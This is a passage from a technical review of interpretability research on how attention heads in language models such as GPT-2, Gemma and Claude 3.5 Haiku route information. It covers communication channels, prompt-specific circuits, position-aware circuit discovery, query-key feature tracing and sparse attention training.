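‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads that interact in the indirect object circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

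The researchers then used SVD to split each sender's combined value and output matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single line. After the split, one or two parts often stood out. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 matched name mover head 9.9 far better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above average. In three of the four S-inhibition heads, deleting the best-matching part reduced the name mover's preference for *Mary* over *John* by 7–14%.

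To find out what such a part carries, they replaced a head's output with chosen points along the part's line. For one part of head 8.10, points on one side made the name mover avoid the first name and points on the other side the second, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement came from the weights alone, so it contained no information about the names in the prompt. This supports the earlier patching result that S-inhibition heads mainly signal a position.

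The same channels also affect a task in which the prompt lists several objects and repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied three parts together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the name mover to different items in the list. With nine or ten items, the regions began to break up. Setting the parts to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The channels can therefore carry a position in a list, although here the researchers supplied the position. They suggest that crowding in this space is one reason the model does worse on longer lists.

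These experiments identify a signal on a known edge and show that it changes where the receiver attends. But the signal doesn't fully control the answer. Patching the channels between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference, yet the model switched to the other name only 35% of the time. The experiments also found no comparable channel into the keys of induction heads, and they relied on a circuit that earlier work had mapped.

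### Circuits for single prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds whole circuits out of channels. Its method, ACC++, refines one from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). ACC++ needs one run of the model on one prompt, with no corrupted prompt or patching.

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with unusually high attention between them.
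2. Split the stream at the destination into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output into the head's channels. Each combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges.
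5. Do the same for signals at the source positions, then repeat the procedure for every earlier head found.

The threshold is a constant divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to. The researchers used a constant of 2.5 for their main experiments, which gives a threshold of 0.83 for the three words in the example above. R ranks first, and removing it lowers the attention from 0.87 to 0.49, which is below the threshold, so the procedure stops and leaves out P.

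This rule misses different connections than testing edges one at a time does. If two heads send the same signal and either is enough, ACC++ keeps removing signals until it has found both, but it can stop after the first if the receiving head needs two different signals.

The circuits are small. On indirect object identification, they average 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for the earlier method, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086. Most signals use only one channel. Removing these signals changed task performance much more than removing random signals did.

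Because each circuit describes one prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether circuits differ between prompts. They used 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with channels. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160m, they formed a larger number of small families that followed the wording.

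Head 9.9 is a name mover in both of GPT-2's families, but it receives different signals in each. In *Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to*, the answer is the second name, *Kelly*. Four heads write a signal at *Kelly* labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at *to*, and head 9.9 attends from *to* to *Kelly*. When the answer is the first name, the signals seem to reflect more general cues, such as words that mirror an earlier part of the sentence. A list of heads would not show this difference, because head 9.9 copies the name in both cases.

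Franco and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the name by a different mechanism in each family of prompts. Part of their evidence is that the signals reaching head 9.9 at *to* point in roughly opposite directions in the two families. But a single signal that marks the answer as first or second would also reverse direction, as the channel in *Talking Heads* does. The different edges upstream are better evidence, but dividing each edge into 64 channels makes circuits overlap less, and the copying experiments in Pythia showed that circuits can differ in many edges and still do the same thing. Inserting the signals from one family into prompts from the other would be a more direct test.

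The labels are also uncertain. To check them at scale, the researchers had one language model describe each signal from the passages where it was strongest. A second model tried to tell such passages from random ones using the description. Its median accuracy was 70% for signals from GPT-2 small, 65% for Pythia-160m and 60% for Gemma-2 2B, where guessing would give 50%. The labels in the *Jack and Kelly* example came from a different model, which the researchers chose for its stronger interpretations, so these scores don't directly apply to those labels.

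A similar pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components. Their circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation with a measure of grammatical distance was 0.83, but it rests on only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call it suggestive.

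ACC++ adds to both descriptions by recording which direction an edge uses and how that direction affects where a head attends. It follows only queries and keys, so it doesn't explain what the head copies once it attends. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so its routes end at MLP blocks.

### The same edge at different positions

Most edge circuits either include an edge at every token position or leave it out entirely. The usual search sums an edge's scores over all positions before ranking it, which can go wrong in two ways. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* illustrates both with small examples.

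| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancellation** | | | |
| Edge A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Edge B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Edge C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| **Overestimation** | | | |
| Edge D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Edge F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects but ranks last because those effects cancel out. Edge D has the largest single-position effect in its group but also ranks last, because the other edges have moderate effects at both positions.

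Both problems occur in GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, taking absolute values before adding across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made in the same way from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. In a similar test for overestimation, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

The remedy is to give every component a separate node at each position. Attribution patching can then score edges within a position as before, but it needs an addition for attention, which connects different positions. The researchers replace a single query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculate the head's output z as z*, and estimate the effect as

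score = (z* − z) · ∇_z m

where m is the task metric. Replacing a value changes what the head copies from a position, while replacing a query or key changes where it attends. The recalculation includes the competition between words for attention, and the straight-line approximation begins only at the head's output.

On the Greater-Than task, all the prompts had the same number of tokens, so each position always had the same role. Circuits that treated positions separately reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this gain comes from how edges are counted. For indirect object prompts, separating positions makes the graph of GPT-2 small about 18 times larger, so an edge kept at every position counts as about 18 edges on average. The saving is real if the model needs the edge at only one position, but it doesn't show that the search found better connections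 between components. Counting each connection once, however many positions it appears at, would separate the saving in positions from any improvement in the choice of connections.

Ordinary prompts differ in length, so the method uses a schema to divide each one into labelled spans. *War* and *Black Plague*, for example, can both fill a span called "subject", even though *Black Plague* has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages the totals over prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can design and apply the schemas. Its schemas worked about as well as human ones when Claude was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

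The Greater-Than task shows why the division matters. The human schema and the automatic schema that used information about important tokens both separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. Without that information, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits found with that schema were less faithful. This makes sense, because the model has to compare the last two digits.

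Separating positions shows which words a connection links and whether it affects the content or the choice of route, but not how the signal encodes anything. The experiments covered three tasks and two models, and there is no independent standard for judging whether a schema is correct. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so if they were named "answer" and "repeated name", the two orders of names in the indirect object task would need separate circuits.

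### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs hold every head's attention pattern fixed, so they can show what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to a given position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, the model continues with *Sally*. With attention patterns fixed, the graph has a strong edge from *Sally* to the output, which explains little about how the model chose that word.

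To explain the choice, the researchers replace the two streams in the attention score with sums of learned features:

score(d, s) = Σ f_i g_j (p_iᵀ Ω q_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here f_i and p_i are the activity and direction of feature i at the destination, and g_j and q_j are those of feature j at the source. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The formula resembles the division into channels, but the directions come from a trained dictionary instead of the head's weights.

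They also need to know which heads carried each edge. An edge that spans many layers could pass through a huge number of chains of heads, so they place features in the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and the part carried by attention is a sum with one term per head. The drawback is that connections through MLP blocks, which are linear with transcoders, are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

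In the *Sally* example, the heads that carried the name responded partly to features for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed these features from the keys of selected heads at *Sally*, leaving the rest of the model's input unchanged. The model then stopped copying *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing about 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

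In the clearest case, the model answers *Yes* when asked whether a banana is yellow, and *No* when the prompt has *red* instead. In both graphs, features at *banana* feed into a feature that represents the statement as plausible or as wrong. The features at *banana* differ slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The relevant difference is in which heads carry the signal. One group attends to *banana* when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't.

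To test this, the researchers strengthened a feature for *red* and weakened one for *yellow* in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from *Yes* to *No*. The same heads seem to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In these cases, the choice of route carries the information about whether the statement is correct. Neither a list of the features active at *banana* nor an edge that combines all the heads would reveal that information.

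This method mainly helps explain routing, although its features also describe what the queries and keys encode. Kamath and colleagues point out that it explains attention scores rather than attention itself. The difference matters in the example with P and R, where P contributes most of *Mary*'s score without favouring her over *John*. The researchers can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. ACC++ handles this competition directly, but its signals are less readable.

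Errors in the features also limit what can be traced. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model used a "correct answer" feature to attend to the right option, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another way to divide attention scores into readable parts. The method also measures how much of each score these parts leave unexplained.

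All the examples from Claude are case studies, and Kamath and colleagues generally don't expect a head to play only the role it has in one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for examining heads across a much wider range of text.

### Training attention to use fewer links

Explaining attention would be easier if heads attended to fewer words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain existing models to do this. They add a gate to every possible link between two positions in a head. The gate is open with probability

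sigmoid(q · k)

where q and k are the query and key. A closed gate sets the attention to exactly zero. Training then solves

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ target

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The balance adjusts automatically. When the loss is below the target, training puts more pressure on closing gates, and when it rises above the target, the pressure eases.

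The retrained GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. In a 64-token text, this leaves GPT-2 with about five to nine links per head, depending on whether the total includes links to later tokens, which are impossible. The loss targets allowed slightly worse predictions, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the heads and links that account for 90% of each model's preference for the right answer. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

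The paper calls these links edges, but they connect token positions within a head, so the numbers aren't comparable with edges between components. Fewer links in the circuits are also to be expected after closing almost all the links in the models, and the reduction in the circuits is smaller than the roughly 230-fold and 450-fold reductions in the models as a whole. The lower number of heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism, because a model could have kept a few links in every head. Each remaining link could still carry more information than before, which neither count measures.

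Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. In ten graphs for GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. Computing a graph's attributions took minutes instead of hours, since closed links can't contribute.

For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, five links carried 80% of the effect from the features for *large* to the answer *small*, a share that involved more than forty heads in the original model. The researchers traced the keys of these links to features for *opposite* and *large*, and the queries mainly to features for words in brackets or quotation marks. They say this agrees with the work on Claude, but it agrees only partly, because Kamath and colleagues found that features for *opposite* affected the queries in a French version of the prompt. The two models may solve the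 task differently.

Sparse training makes routing easier to study by leaving fewer routes to examine. It doesn't explain why a gate opens, so it complements methods that trace attention scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse training. Fine-tuning can change how a model computes its predictions even when the predictions stay the same. Draye and colleagues recommend against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations. To test how well those circuits describe the original model, researchers could keep only the same connections in it and check whether it still gives the same answers.
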